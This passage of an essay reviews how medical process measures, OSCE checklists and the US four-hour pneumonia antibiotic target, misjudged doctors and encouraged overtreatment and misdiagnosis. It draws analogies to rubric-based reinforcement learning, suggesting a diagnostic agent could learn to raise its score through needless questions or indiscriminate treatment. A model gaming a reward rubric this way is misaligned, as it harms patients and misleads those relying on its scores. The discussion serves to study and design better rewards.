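Checklists later became common in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which candidates move between stations and deal with an actor or a task at each one. An examiner ticks off their questions and actions on a list. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, residents and experienced family doctors on psychiatric cases. The experienced doctors scored worse than the trainees on the checklists, although they scored better when examiners rated the whole performance.

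A likely explanation is that experienced doctors recognize a pattern early and ask fewer, better-chosen questions, so they skip items that a trainee works through. Training a diagnostic agent on such a checklist could teach it to ask the same routine questions as a trainee. That may be safer for an agent with poor judgement, since routine questions can catch something unexpected. For a more capable agent, it would add questions and tests without improving the diagnosis.

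Later evidence supports checklists. In examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training, ratings and checklist scores rose equally with experience at 13 of 27 stations. At only one station did ratings rise while checklist scores did not. Residents finished medical school much more recently than doctors with years of practice, so this doesn't directly contradict the result from Hodges and colleagues, but it does show that checklist scores can reflect growing skill over part of a doctor's career.

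The content of the checklist also matters. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), four clinicians cut long checklists down to the items that helped distinguish between the competing diagnoses in each case. Scores from 155 final-year medical students were more reliable on the short lists (0.92 versus 0.80). Each item also separated strong students from weak ones better, and the actors who filled in the lists made fewer errors. The short lists gave more precise scores, but the figures don't show that those scores predict correct diagnoses. They do undermine the assumption that a longer rubric is better. SIFT's extra credit for decisive findings follows a similar principle, though one of its two models did badly on pancreatitis.

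### Antibiotics within four hours

A process score can misjudge doctors, as examinations show, and it can also change what they do. One example is a US target that called for hospitals to give pneumonia patients their first antibiotic within four hours of arrival. From 2004, authorities published each hospital's results.

There was good reason to treat pneumonia quickly. In *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* (O'Reilly, 2008), Mark Metersky, a lung specialist who advised the national pneumonia programme, said that many patients had been waiting six, eight or ten hours for antibiotics and that some were dying as a result. Today's Hospitalist's *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* describes the main evidence for the four-hour target, a study of nearly 14,000 older patients. Among those who had not already taken antibiotics, 6.8% of patients treated within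 four hours died in hospital, compared with 7.4% of those treated later. But no randomized trial had tested earlier treatment, and the patients in this study were already known to have pneumonia, whereas an emergency doctor must first decide whether a coughing patient has it.

The hospital's score was

patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who got antibiotics within four hours / all patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis.

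A patient with heart failure who received antibiotics by mistake dropped out of this calculation once doctors corrected the diagnosis. If nobody corrected it, the patient counted as a success. Giving antibiotics early to anyone who might have pneumonia could therefore raise the score but never lower it.

*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared 518 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia before and after the four-hour recommendation. The share treated within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, and the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. The number of correct admission diagnoses rose from about 151 to 188, and the number of incorrect ones rose from about 48 to 131. Mortality didn't change significantly.

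*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) studied 548 patients at a Baltimore hospital before and after the target for giving antibiotics dropped from eight hours to four. Diagnoses became less accurate, with the share of patients who met standard criteria for pneumonia at admission falling from 45.9% to 33.8%. The average wait for antibiotics didn't fall significantly, going from 167 minutes to 158. It was already well below four hours before the change, so the hospital had little to gain from the new target.

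### What the defenders of the target replied

Dale Bratzler, who had helped with the research behind the target, told O'Reilly that blaming it for misdiagnosis "makes no sense at all". Bratzler pointed out that Welker and colleagues had studied a single hospital, and that a 2005 revision had excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain.

National data gave the defenders stronger support. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) analysed 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. After public reporting began, doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 11% of visits, up from 10%, and gave antibiotics in 35%, up from 34%. Neither change was statistically significant. At the hospitals with the best scores, patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes to see a doctor, compared with 66 minutes at the hospitals with the worst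 scores. Other patients also waited less at the best-scoring hospitals. Much of the difference between good and bad scores may therefore have come from a real improvement in care.

But the survey didn't record whether the diagnoses were correct. A stable rate of pneumonia diagnoses could hide an increase in errors if missed cases and false alarms rose together, though the researchers had no particular reason to expect that. The national study also measured the effect of publishing scores, whereas Kanwar and colleagues were concerned with a target that insurers had linked to payments. In a separate pilot scheme that paid for performance, hospitals with higher scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and other conditions that didn't require them. Reinforcement learning is more like payment than publication, because the score directly determines which behaviour the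 agent repeats.

According to Poyer (2008), *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*, the National Quality Forum, which endorses such measures, withdrew its support for the four-hour target for the first antibiotic dose in April 2007 because of "unintended consequences" and endorsed six hours instead. Federal rules kept the four-hour version in use until the end of 2008. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients receive the first dose in the emergency department.

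In *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), Wachter and colleagues warned against applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients without one. Rubrics for diagnostic agents carry the same risk when physicians write the criteria after reading how a case ended. Wachter and colleagues also suggested that some measures should use bands of acceptable performance instead of expecting a perfect score. HCPLive reports a similar proposal from Metersky and colleagues, who found that some patients' pneumonia would probably have been impossible to diagnose within four hours and suggested a goal of about 75% to 80%. For an agent, that would mean no further reward above a certain rubric score.

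A later US measure, described in the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3671*, counts hospital patients who are treated for pneumonia without meeting the diagnostic criteria for it. A hospital that treats every coughing patient for pneumonia gets a worse result on this measure, whereas the four-hour score could not show the problem.
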